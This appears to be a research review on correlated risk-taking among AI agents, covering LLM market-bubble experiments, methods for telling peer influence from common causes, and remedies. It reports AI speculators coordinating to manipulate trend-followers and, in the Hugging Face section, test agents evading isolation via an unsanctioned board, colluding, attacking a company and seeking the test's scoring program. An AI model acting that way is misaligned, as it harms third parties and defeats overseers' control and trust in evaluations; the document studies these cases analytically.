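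Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need a model of middling ability, one that can extrapolate a trend but can't work out the true value, and that the model must also make aggressive forecasts. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its bubbles disappeared. In the song experiment, the models that reasoned followed the crowd less, but here reasoning seems to help a model extrapolate a trend.

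The strongest models may have traded steadily partly because they recognised the experiment. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could identify the 2008 study from its instructions. Saxena and colleagues argue that this familiarity did not drive the results, since no model could recall how high the human bubbles had gone and none reproduced them exactly. But a model could still have recognised a textbook exercise and given the textbook value, in which case it might trade less steadily in an unfamiliar market.

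### Mixing the models

When all six traders are copies of one model, it is hard to tell how much of a bubble comes from their interaction and how much from a shared tendency to extrapolate. Saxena and colleagues therefore also put six different models in one market. In single-model markets, two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, always formed bubbles, and the other four never did.

If only those two followed the trend with a sensitivity of 2 while the rest forecast 60, k would be about 0.63 and any rise would fade. But 52% of the 50 runs produced a bubble. The other models must have followed the trend too, because the price went well above 655, which is about the highest it could have reached if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60.

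All 50 runs used the same six models and instructions, and differed only in the models' random choices. In some runs, the price stayed close to 60 throughout. In 12% of runs, the first half was fairly calm and the second half was volatile, with a bubble. Saxena and colleagues also split the agents' average squared forecasting error into a part caused by disagreement and a part caused by errors the agents shared. The shared part was 41%, even though the agents ran on different models.

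This is some of the clearest evidence so far that interaction alone can produce correlated risk-taking among language models. The true value never changed and no news arrived, yet agents that were cautious in markets with only their own kind joined a bubble when the price rose in a mixed market. However, Saxena and colleagues tested only one such mixture. The forecasts also set the price directly, so agents could push it up without needing money.

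### Markets with real orders

Two other studies required agents to buy and sell with limited cash. Both used an asset worth 14 throughout. It paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, cash earned 5% per round, and every share was redeemed for 14 at the end. Agents couldn't borrow or sell shares they didn't own.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested six models in markets of 20 identical agents over 30 rounds and ran 19 human markets for comparison. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models in markets of 20 agents over 20 rounds. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14, measured by root mean squared error.

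| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of all markets) | 20.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | Below 0.1 |

Henning and colleagues concluded that language models trade more rationally than people and form only muted bubbles. Even the worst model in either study mispriced the asset much less than Henning and colleagues' human participants did. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet priced the same asset about six times further from its true value in Ouyang and Sui's markets than in Henning and colleagues'. Details of the set-up, such as the prompt, seem to matter a great deal, so one experiment isn't enough to call any of these models stable or prone to bubbles.

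Ouyang and Sui's prompt told agents that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times, but bubbles still formed. When the price had just risen by 10%, agents raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by 4 to 6 percentage points, and agents with higher forecasts were more likely to buy. When bids exceeded offers by 100, the price rose by roughly 0.8 to 1.8 in the next round, which gave agents a new rise to extrapolate. While the price was above 14, agents wrote more often that the share was overpriced and that they planned to sell it to someone else.

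Agents holding a share at a profit were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers. Ouyang and Sui treat this as a bias inherited from human text, but in a boom it should weaken the feedback loop by adding sellers as the price rises.

In a further test, the experimenters told every agent to chase trends, and the bubbles grew. This shows that bubbles depend on agents' sensitivity to trends, but it does not show that agents would become more sensitive without such an instruction.

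Mixing models had no consistent effect. Ouyang and Sui paired models in markets of 24 agents. In some pairings, mispricing fell between the levels of the two models alone, while in others it was about as bad as with the more bubble-prone model alone. When Henning and colleagues combined all six of their models, the price stayed near 14 in two of three markets and a bubble formed in the third.

These simulations differ in how much comes from outside.

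| Simulation | True value | Imposed chance events | Agents move the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | Constant | None | Yes, through forecasts |
| Henning and colleagues | Constant | Random dividends | Yes, through orders |
| Ouyang and Sui | Constant | Random dividends | Yes, through orders |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Changes at random | Changes in value | Yes, through orders |
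| Li and colleagues | Unknown (real shares) | All price changes | No |

Random dividends don't change the share's value, but every agent sees them, so a run of high dividends could make all agents optimistic at once. The forecasting market is therefore the purest case without an outside shock.

### Planning agents and trend-followers

Some agents may profit from trend-followers without being misled by the trend themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports on research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein that shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate trend-followers ("positive-feedback investors"). Dou and Goldstein's earlier work found tacit collusion among trading programs.

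Planning would matter because of the feedback rule. Suppose k is 0.8 and a speculator's purchase raises the price by 1%, so the speculator pays 1% more than the starting price. If it sells in the next round, its sale pushes the price back down and it loses about 0.2%. If it waits while trend-followers carry the price up to 5% above the start, it can sell at about 4% above and gain 3%. A program that judged purchases only by the next round's result would stop making this one, whereas a program that planned several rounds ahead would not.

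Two speculators do better by acting together. If both buy at once, each pays 2% above the starting price, the price climbs to 10% above it, and they can sell together at about 8% above it, for a gain of 6% each. Buying is therefore a strategic complement for them. Selling is harder to coordinate, because each would gain even more by selling just before the other. The trend-followers lose because they buy as the price rises and sell as it falls. This example involves no news about the asset.

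The Wharton finding is about what such speculators could do and isn't evidence that deployed agents do it. In the nearest test with language models, Saxena and colleagues placed a single stronger model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. The two stronger models they examined closely, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote about how the other participants were probably forecasting and based its own forecast on that.

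| Sixth agent | Its average earnings per round | Average earnings of each Qwen | Rounds from start of bubble to peak | Rounds to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

Gemini earned the most and made bubbles rise and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubbles down but earned less than the agents around it. A company choosing between the two on earnings alone would pick the one that made the market less stable. Gemini earned points for accurate forecasts and had no partner to coordinate with, so it wasn't trying to manipulate anyone.

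Gemini also had an unfair advantage, because it sometimes referred to the price formula, which the prompt had not given it.

### Scoring whether agents raise risk together

A bubble shows that agents' actions were correlated, but not which actions caused the damage. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) try to trace an extreme event back to individual actions. They replay a simulation many times, replacing different sets of actions with a safe default, such as holding instead of trading. An action's contribution φ is the average change in the final risk when the original action is restored in place of the default. In the market simulation, risk is a running average of squared errors in predicting the market's return, with recent errors weighted most.

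Their synchronisation score for one time step is

|sum of all agents' contributions| / sum of their absolute values,

which they then average over time. If three agents contribute +3, +2 and −1, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. If all three raise risk or all three lower it, the score is 1. If increases and decreases cancel exactly, it is 0.

Tang and colleagues applied this to three simulations with five language models each.

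| Simulation | Agents | Synchronisation score | Score if signs were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial market | 10 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.25 |
| Whole economy | 10 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.25 |
| Social network | 20 | 0.42–0.73 | 0.18 |

They conclude that agents tend to raise and lower risk together, and count scores above 0.3 as high. The last column, which is not theirs, shows the average score if every agent contributed equally and independently raised or lowered risk with equal probability. Unequal contributions push this chance score higher, to about 0.32 for ten agents if their contributions follow a normal distribution. The market's scores are therefore about what independent agents would produce, which weakens the conclusion for the market. The other two simulations look more synchronised.

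Even a high score would have several possible explanations. Tang and colleagues analysed only runs that ended in an extreme event (five for each model and simulation), and such runs are more likely to contain moments when many agents raised risk at once. The score also can't distinguish agents that respond to one another from agents that respond to the same information. In the market simulation, most of the risk built up just before the event. Tang and colleagues call this an "immediate shock", meaning that the risk formed suddenly, not that it came from outside.

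### When similar traders lose less

*Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, finds that whether traders that act alike suffer larger losses depends on the market. In its simulation, traders learn from their profits and losses. The market becomes thinner when orders pile up on one side or prices turn volatile, so each trade then moves the price further. All traders also follow two common safety rules: a cap on borrowing, and volatility targeting, which means holding less of an asset when its price swings more.

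Making the traders more similar almost always crowded them into the same positions, but it did not always increase their expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. When trades moved prices strongly and traders learned fast, greater similarity reduced this loss.

The safety rules cause the reversal. Suppose a trader may hold $100 of an asset when its daily volatility is 1%, and proportionately less when volatility is higher. If crowded trading raises volatility to 4%, the limit falls to $25, and a 10% crash then costs the trader $2.50 instead of $10. Very similar traders in a sensitive market trigger such spikes together, so they all cut their positions at once.

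This happens where trades move prices most, which is surprising because forced sales should do the most harm there, as with portfolio insurance in 1987. In the simulation, the benefit of smaller positions apparently outweighs the harm from the sales needed to reach them, but it might not in a market where traders cannot sell quickly.

The effect also depends on what the traders share. Sharing the same signals mainly made periods of high stress last longer, while sharing the same learning rule mainly made them start more often. Sharing only a model of risk had comparatively little effect. Two groups of traders whose trades are equally similar could therefore differ in how long periods of high stress last and how often they start.

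## How to tell interaction from a common cause

A record of trades or messages can show how similarly a group of agents behaved, but usually not why. Agents that all sell at once may be reacting to one another, or they may share a model that would have made each of them sell anyway.

### The reflection problem

Suppose the agents in a fleet take a forbidden shortcut in 40% of their tasks. As in the earlier toy model of harmful actions, each agent's rate is its own leaning a plus b times the fleet's average rate. The average is then a/(1 − b), which equals 40% for many combinations of a and b.

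| Own leaning a | Peer influence b | Fleet average | Average if agents stop influencing one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 4% | 0.9 | 40% | 4% |

Watching the fleet for longer would measure the 40% more precisely but not reveal which row is right. The difference matters to an operator because isolating the agents would nearly eliminate the shortcuts if the last row is right, but would have no effect on them if the first row is.

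Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the reflection problem. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Without some knowledge of optics and human behaviour, an observer could not tell, however often they watched, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

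Differences between agents can sometimes help separate interaction from a common cause. Suppose agents with larger budgets take more shortcuts. Within a fleet, an extra $1,000 raises an agent's shortcut rate by 2 percentage points. Between fleets, an extra $1,000 in the average budget raises the average rate by 4 points, because each agent responds to its own budget and to its peers' higher rate. The within-fleet effect is 1 − b times the between-fleet effect, where b is the effect of peers' average rate on an agent's own rate, so b is 0.5.

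Manski shows that this calculation fails if all agents within each fleet have the same budget or if all fleets have the same average budget, because it compares both agents within a fleet and fleets with each other. The calculation also assumes that fleets don't differ in some other way that affects risk. If the richer fleets happen to run on a model that takes more risks, that could explain the extra 2 points without any peer influence.

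The researcher also has to know who observes whom, because Manski proved that no one can infer this from behaviour alone. Operators of AI agents can look this up if their logs record which messages each agent read.

### Changing what agents see

Experiments avoid most of these problems, and they are easier to run with AI agents than with people because an operator can restart the same agents from the same state.

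One test is to run each agent alone, with the same task and data but no view of its peers, so that any remaining similarity comes from a common cause. The single Q-learner in the simulated fund served this purpose. However, hiding the peers may remove more than their influence, because the agent also loses any useful facts they had discovered and its prompt becomes shorter.

Shuffling keeps the prompt the same length because each agent still sees a list of peers' choices, but the operator takes the list from an earlier run and assigns it at random. Suppose half the agents see a list in which 80% of peers skipped a safety check, and the other half see a list in which 20% did. If 70% of the first half and 30% of the second half then skip the check, the lists caused the difference. In the mean-field model, this response corresponds to a conformity strength β of about 0.7, which is too weak for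 a majority to sustain itself.

The equivalent test for a market is to replay recorded prices, so that agents see prices move but cannot move them. If they all still buy as the price rises, they share a response to rising prices. Comparing the replay with a live market shows how much more they buy when their own purchases can push the price up.

These comparisons require the environment to stay fixed, as in the forecasting markets where the asset was always worth 60. If the model's provider releases an update between the run with peers and the run without them, the update could explain the whole difference between them. Alternating the two kinds of run makes this less likely.

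### The spread between worlds

An operator can also run the same population several times in separate worlds, as in the song experiment, with the same starting conditions but fresh random choices. If 100 agents each skip the check with probability 50%, independently of one another, the share that skips will vary between worlds with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

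Suppose the observed spread is 30 points. Applying the formula for the variance of an average to agents in the same world gives

0.30² = 0.25 × [(1 − ρ)/100 + ρ],

so ρ is about 0.35. The share varies between worlds as much as it would with only three independent agents.

The test can detect weak correlation even with few worlds. With 16 worlds, independent agents would produce a measured spread of about 3.2 to 6.8 points 95% of the time. A spread of 7 points would therefore be evidence of correlation, although it implies a ρ of only 0.01. A spread well below 3 points would suggest that agents avoid one another's choices.

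A shared design shifts every world in the same direction. If all the agents run on a model that skips the check 90% of the time, about 90% of them will skip it in every world, with a spread of 3 percentage points. Interaction can make that share vary more between worlds.

But interaction can also lead every world to the same outcome, and then the spread between worlds can't distinguish interaction from a common cause. In the naming game, some large populations settled on the same word in nearly every run, even though the agents had no initial preference for it. The table shows why the test needs a baseline of agents run alone.

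| Population of 100 agents | Skip when alone | Average when together | Spread between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction, no shared leaning | 50% | 50% | 5 points |
| No interaction, shared design favours skipping | 90% | 90% | 3 points |
| Interaction drives worlds apart | 50% | 50% | 30 points |
| Interaction leads every world to the same end | 50% | 90% | About 3 points |

The second and fourth populations look the same when the agents are together, and only the baseline distinguishes them.

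A wide spread doesn't prove interaction either if something else varies between worlds. If each world drew its own news feed at random, the feed would push all the agents in that world the same way, widening the spread even without interaction. To rule this out, the operator would have to give every world the same feed or give each agent its own.

### How many events do earlier events trigger?

Outside the laboratory there is usually only one world. Researchers then look for signs in the timing of events, often with a Hawkes process, a model also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Some events arise spontaneously at a rate μ, and every event temporarily raises the chance of more. A common version sets the total rate at time t to

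λ(t) = μ + n × Σ (1/τ) exp[−(t − tᵢ)/τ],

where the sum covers all earlier event times tᵢ, and τ determines how quickly an event's influence fades. The branching ratio n is the average number of events that one event directly triggers.

When n is below 1, each spontaneous event eventually leads to n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n) others. Triggered events therefore make up a fraction n of the total. At n = 0.7, ten spontaneous events lead to about 23 more, or 70% of all 33 events.

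In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette fitted this model to about 24 million price changes in a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They estimated that outside information caused 70% of the changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 onwards. If so, most price changes in the later years were reactions to earlier ones.

The main criticism is that changing conditions can look like triggering. As *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) explains, triggering makes event counts vary more than they would if events were independent. Over long periods, the variance of the count divided by its mean is 1/(1 − n)². If a fleet averages 100 trades an hour, the hourly count has a standard deviation of 10 when the trades are independent and about 33 when n is 0.7.

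Now suppose that no trade triggers another, but the fleet has more work in some hours than in others, so it averages 130 trades an hour in half the hours and 70 in the rest. The standard deviation is then about 32, and the formula gives n ≈ 0.68. A researcher would conclude that earlier trades triggered about two thirds of the total, when they triggered none.

*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) shows that the usual way of fitting the model has the same problem. It gave estimates of n close to 1 for independent events whose rate sometimes changed, although the true value was 0. Filimonov and Sornette used this result to reject Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud's claim that markets had operated near n = 1 for decades, and stood by their own estimates of 0.7 to 0.8 for recent years.

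Their earlier study limited the effect of changing conditions by fitting the model to periods of 10 to 30 minutes. But a burst of news within ten minutes could still inflate n. The model also leaves out events from before each period, so it counts some triggered events as spontaneous, which lowers the estimate of n.

Even a correct estimate of n would not measure herding. Filimonov and Sornette note that traders often split a large order into many small ones, so a single trader carrying out a plan can produce a long chain of related events. Their model also ignores direction, so a rise followed by a fall counts the same as two rises. With logs that identify each AI agent, researchers could separate an agent's reactions to others from its reactions to its own earlier actions, but changes in workload would remain a problem.

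### An early warning that sounds more often without herding

In *GeomHerd*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2026) try to detect herding before it shows up in prices. Their method links two agents if they took the same action in more than half of the last 100 steps. It then calculates the curvature of each link, which is high when the two agents are linked to mostly the same others. It signals herding when the average curvature of the positively curved links rises well above its earlier level.

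The alarm was tested in a simulated market of 66 traders. In 240 runs, the traders influenced one another strongly enough to herd, and in 160 runs they did not. The alarm sounded a median of 272 steps before herding. The table compares two settings of the alarm with two earlier methods that use correlations between prices.

| Method | Alarm in herding runs | False alarm in other runs | Median warning |
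|---|---|---|---|
| GeomHerd, sensitive setting | 52% | 76% | 272 steps |
| GeomHerd, strict setting | 4% | 7% | 178 steps |
| Price correlations (curvature) | 95% | 55% | 80 steps |
| Price correlations (Lap-CSAD) | 85% | 23% | 42 steps too late |

At both settings, GeomHerd's alarm sounded in a larger share of runs without herding than of runs with it. Herding occurred in 60% of all runs but in only about 51% of those where the sensitive alarm sounded, so that alarm is weak evidence against herding. The long warning time doesn't compensate for this, because it is measured only in herding runs where the alarm sounded. An alarm that went off at random early in a run would also appear to have a long warning time.

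Curvature separated orderly from disorderly groups almost perfectly in a model of flocking particles. But Yang and colleagues measured it at the moment the particles aligned, so the result doesn't show that curvature can predict alignment.

Even a more accurate alarm of this kind would not identify the cause. It links agents that make the same choices, whether or not they influenced each other, so copies of one model could form a tight cluster without ever interacting.

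### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

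These figures show strongly correlated behaviour, but it has three overlapping explanations. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal OpenAI model. The agents were all taking the same kind of security test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They were also reading one another's messages.

The timing suggests that the messages mattered. Agents began using the board on the evening of 8 July, but the attack started early on 11 July, and the number of agents joining it peaked between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC that day. If the model and the task alone had been enough to cause the attack, the agents that had already been running for days would probably have attacked earlier and at more scattered times.

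However, agents learned from the messages both that an attack was possible and that others were taking part. Sharing a discovery counts as interaction, but it is less clear whether agents joined because their peers had joined or would have used the discovery without knowing what the others did.

The agents' stated reasons don't establish whether interaction or a common cause led them to join. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

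| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or gaining access to the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Agents most often gave reasons that came from the shared task, and fewer mentioned their peers. One agent gave both reasons: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But Wijk and colleagues did not check the classifications closely, and an agent can follow a crowd without saying so.

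Suppose the same agents had learned of the same opportunity but had seen no sign of others taking it. If 90% had still attacked, seeing others join would explain almost none of the participation, whereas if only 5% had, it would explain nearly all of it. The record is consistent with both possibilities, so this is another instance of the reflection problem.

Agents that never found the board aren't a suitable baseline, because those that did had usually received an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat. There is only one attack to study, so there is no spread between worlds to measure. The board did recur. Agents had used an earlier one in June, OpenAI erased it by 6 July, and newly launched agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. This suggests that the model and the task made such boards likely, but it doesn't show that they made the attack likely.

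The three causes may also depend on one another. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had some training in collaboration, which could have made them more responsive to messages. In that case, a different model might have ignored the same board, and it would make no sense to divide the 700 participants into those influenced by the model and those influenced by the messages.

Separating the causes would require comparison runs in a sealed simulation, with several worlds for each condition. Some agents would receive no messages, some would receive only the discovery, and some would also see others joining. Repeating the runs with solvable tasks, and then with another model, would show how much the task and the model contributed. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them its researchers had no access to it either.

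## What prevents or breaks up correlated risk-taking

A remedy helps only if it addresses the cause of the correlation. Hiding agents' choices from one another doesn't fix a flaw they all share, and adding a second model does little if every agent is pursuing the same bonus.

| Remedy | Link it cuts | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the peer weight | Rewards that depend on peers | Theory | Noisier feedback for learning agents |
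| Charge for crowded positions | Gains from joining the others | Theory | Agents may avoid a good option |
| Hide, delay or shuffle information about peers | Copying and conformity | Theory and experiments with language models | Agents lose useful information |
| Mix models | Shared design | Simulations and small experiments, with mixed results | Weaker models join the fleet |
| Vary settings and timing | Reacting at the same moment | One detailed simulation | Some agents act too early or too late |
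| Limit joint moves | Feedback through prices | The same simulation | The limit can block ordinary activity |

### Changing the reward

In the trading fleet described earlier, cutting the peer weight θ from 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce each agent's shared holding from $50,000 to $20,000. But comparing an agent with its peers also has a use, because it removes luck that they all share. Suppose shared luck typically moves every agent's profit by $2,000 per round, and an agent's own luck moves it by a further $1,000. In a large fleet, the variance of an agent's score is then

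(1 − θ)² × 2,000² + 1,000².

Lowering θ, the strength of competition between agents, would slow learning for an agent that learns from its own score. The agent would need about 1.7 times as many rounds at θ = 0.5 as at θ = 0.8 to detect the same improvement in its strategy, and 4.3 times as many at θ = 0. Lowering θ can also increase risk-taking, as it does for the bold agents in Lacker and Soret's model.

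An operator could instead keep the comparison and deduct a crowding fee from each agent's score. Suppose the fee is 0.32% of the agent's shared holding for every $1,000 in the fleet's average holding. With the earlier numbers and θ = 0.8, this exactly cancels the incentive to match peers, and every agent goes back to holding $10,000. At that level, the fee is 3.2% of the holding, compared with an expected return of 4%.

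A flat fee of 3.2% would also bring holdings down to $10,000, but it would leave the feedback between agents in place. If the agents came to expect a return of 5%, their holdings would rise to $22,500 under the flat fee and only $12,500 under the crowding fee. The crowding fee is a bookkeeping entry, so it need not cost the operator money, but the operator has to know what every agent holds, which is difficult when the agents belong to different companies. The experiments with language models described earlier did not vary the peer weight or a crowding fee, so the support for both remedies is theoretical.

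### Hiding, delaying and shuffling

Agents can copy each other only if they see what others chose. In the song experiment, most models copied less when the songs were not ranked by popularity. Hiding the counts altogether would stop the copying, but agents would also lose any useful information in the counts.

Delaying when agents see each other's choices can preserve most of that information. In the library example, suppose the first 15 of the 100 agents decide without seeing one another's choices, and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. The later agents start with 15 independent test results, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 15.5% to about 3%. The average number of wrong decisions falls from about 16 to 7. The delay hurts the first 15 agents, who are each wrong 30% of the time.

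Briefly hiding agents' choices from one another might also break up an existing majority. In the example of the coding fleet, 90% of agents have settled on skipping a safety check. If the operator hides the others' choices for one day and the agents act on their own leaning, about 45% skip. This is below the dividing line of 60%, so once the choices are visible again, the fleet moves towards 5%. It then tends to stay there because of the same hysteresis that had kept the old majority in place. This is only the model's prediction, and it depends on the agents' own leaning being sound.

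### Filtering out harmful influence

An operator might prefer to let agents see one another's answers and block only the harmful effects. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tested whether this is possible. Language models answered multiple-choice questions alone, saw how many peers had chosen a different answer, then answered again. Hu counted a change of answer as harmful if the first answer was right and beneficial if the first answer was wrong.

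By these definitions, blocking only the harmful changes requires knowing whether the first answer was right. Hu looked for signs of whether it was right in the models' stated confidence, the probabilities they gave to each answer and their internal activity. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the best signal ranked the right one higher 64% to 89% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%), depending on the model and the questions.

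A filter strict enough to catch about 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Hu then altered the models' internal activity to increase or decrease their reliance on their first answers. Within the practical range, this changed how often they revised, but harmful and beneficial changes rose and fell together.

The results support the claim that filtering out bad peer influence also loses good influence. A crude filter can still be worthwhile where most influence is bad. In one set of 452 answer changes by the model Qwen2.5-7B, 333 were harmful, so blocking every change would have saved 333 right answers and lost at most 119. That ratio partly reflects the experiment's design, because Hu constructed the peers to disagree with the model, which made them wrong whenever it was right.

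When agents revised their answers in response to one another, groups that began mostly right converged on the right answer, and groups that began mostly wrong usually became unanimous in their mistake. Neither hiding how confident the peers were nor increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents changed this.

Visible disagreement did help. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when their peers were divided. An operator could therefore avoid presenting the answers of many identical copies as a consensus. Hu also recommends giving agents new evidence or an outside check before they revise their answers, which is plausible but was not part of these experiments. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, which introduced a test of conformity called BenchForm, explores giving the model a stronger persona and making it reflect on its answer. Neither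 remedy adds outside information, so Hu's argument suggests that both would also tend to reduce good influence along with bad.

### A simulation of AI wealth advice

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, compared several remedies in one simulated market, where AI agents manage the savings of many clients. The agents are programs with fixed rules, not language models. Each agent forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. Half the agents follow a volatility target, which cuts their holdings when prices swing more. Another rule, the drawdown rule, halves holdings after a loss of more than 15%, and 30% of the agents follow it. All the agents' trades move prices, and the underlying returns come from real American share prices between 1990 and 2022.

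Kohli first calculated how many independent decision-makers the agents' views amount to. For a very large number of clients, this is

1/[(1 − u)(v + (1 − v)H)].

Here u is the share of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, and v is the share of the rest that all models have in common. H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. One company had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. With u = 0.4 and v = 0.48, millions of clients are equivalent to about two independent decision-makers. Even if no two clients shared a provider, they would be equivalent to only 3.5. The value of v comes from Ross and colleagues' trading scenarios, which probably overstate how alike models are in single decisions.

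This lack of variety did not cause market-wide selling. Kohli measured extreme selling as the five-day fall in the market, caused by the agents' own trades, that was exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall did not increase when more agents used the same model. It did increase with the share of the market that agents managed, from 0.62% at a 1% share to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. It was also 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with traditional automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

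Agents with the same view mostly move money from one share to another, crowding into the same companies without selling the market as a whole. Market-wide selling occurs when automatic risk rules make everyone cut their holdings at once. The table shows how each remedy changed extreme selling and clients' risk-adjusted annual return, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Remedy | Extreme selling | Clients' risk-adjusted return (percentage points a year) |
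|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
| More personal views (u = 0.8) | +6% ± 3 | +0.41 ± 0.13 |
| Strong random noise in each view | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Varied risk settings | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
| Participation limit | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
| Varied settings, spread trades and limit together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

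Varying how and when agents acted was useful here, but random noise in their beliefs backfired. It made them replace their whole portfolio about 11 times a year instead of once, and clients paid for those trades.

When the agents' combined orders exceed 20% of a day's trading volume, the participation limit caps them at 10%. On its own, the limit took effect on 14.6% of days. A stricter version cut extreme selling by 59% but took effect on more than half of all days. Combined with the other two remedies, the limit took effect on only 0.7% of days.

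Applying such a limit requires knowing the agents' combined orders. Kohli proposes that platforms report only totals, with random noise added to protect individual clients. With ten million clients, the limit worked as well on these noisy totals as on exact ones. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on many extra days.

When Kohli changed the model's assumptions in 14 ways, the combination still reduced extreme selling by 59% to 70%. The effect on clients ranged from a loss of about 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7, and none of these estimates was distinguishable from zero. So "no measurable cost" is a fair description, but clients could still bear a real cost.

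The best remedy also depends on the rule that causes the selling. When all agents used volatility targets, varying their settings cut extreme selling by 65%, and spreading out their trades cut it by 19%. When all used drawdown rules, spreading out trades cut it by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli attributes the lack of a clear effect to clients with different portfolios already hitting their loss limits at different times.

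Varying agents' loss limits may also achieve little because some agents then sell earlier, which deepens smaller falls. Suppose 100 agents all sell after a 10% fall, and their sales together lower the price by another 2 percentage points. A 9% fall triggers no sales, and a 10% fall becomes 12%. If their limits are instead spread evenly between 5% and 15%, the 10% fall becomes only 11.25%, but the 9% fall becomes 10%.

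Having more providers limited the damage from a mistake at one of them. When Kohli fed false pessimism to the largest provider's agents for five days, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When all providers received the same false news, the number of providers made almost no difference.

### Whether this carries over to risk without a shock

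Kohli's simulation shows how agents amplify declines, but its remedies may not prevent a risky position from building up without an outside change. The volatility rules reacted mostly to swings in the underlying returns, which the agents did not cause. Feedback between the agents' sales and the price was weak. Even when Kohli made it easier for sales to reinforce one another and gave every agent the risk rules, a 1% fall caused further sales worth only about 0.06%. In this report's terms, the varied settings mainly broke up a common reaction to an outside change. The agents also earned no reward for beating their peers and did not copy one another.

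Spreading out trades works in the simulation because new buyers gradually absorb earlier sales. Many other shared risks have no such recovery. In the shortcut game, skipping spreads more slowly if a tenth of agents reconsider each round than if all do, but from the same starting point it still spreads to everyone. The slower pace would give an operator more time to notice and intervene.

Using more providers did not reduce market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation. Saxena and colleagues' forecasting market had no outside shock, and mixing six models did not reliably prevent bubbles there.

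### The case against diversity

Diversity can also prevent agents from settling on a good common choice. In the conformity model of the coding fleet, all agents shared one leaning (h = −0.1), and the share skipping the check could settle at 90% or 5%. If half the agents instead lean strongly towards skipping (h = 0.9) and the other half strongly against it (h = −1.1), the average leaning is unchanged, but the share settles at about 44% from any starting point. Diversity therefore removes both the outcome in which most agents skip the check and the one in which most run it.

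If harm is proportional to the number of agents that skip, variety reduces expected harm here only when the uniform fleet would have ended up in the bad state more than about 46% of the time. The case for variety is stronger if harm rises faster than the number of agents that skip, for example if a project survives the failure of half its agents but not of nearly all of them.

Diversity can also make decisions worse. In Hu's experiments on one set of questions, groups of different models got 60% to 66% of answers right, while their best member alone got 71% to 77%. An operator who replaces some copies of the best model with weaker ones may therefore get less accurate decisions even when there is no correlated risk-taking to prevent.

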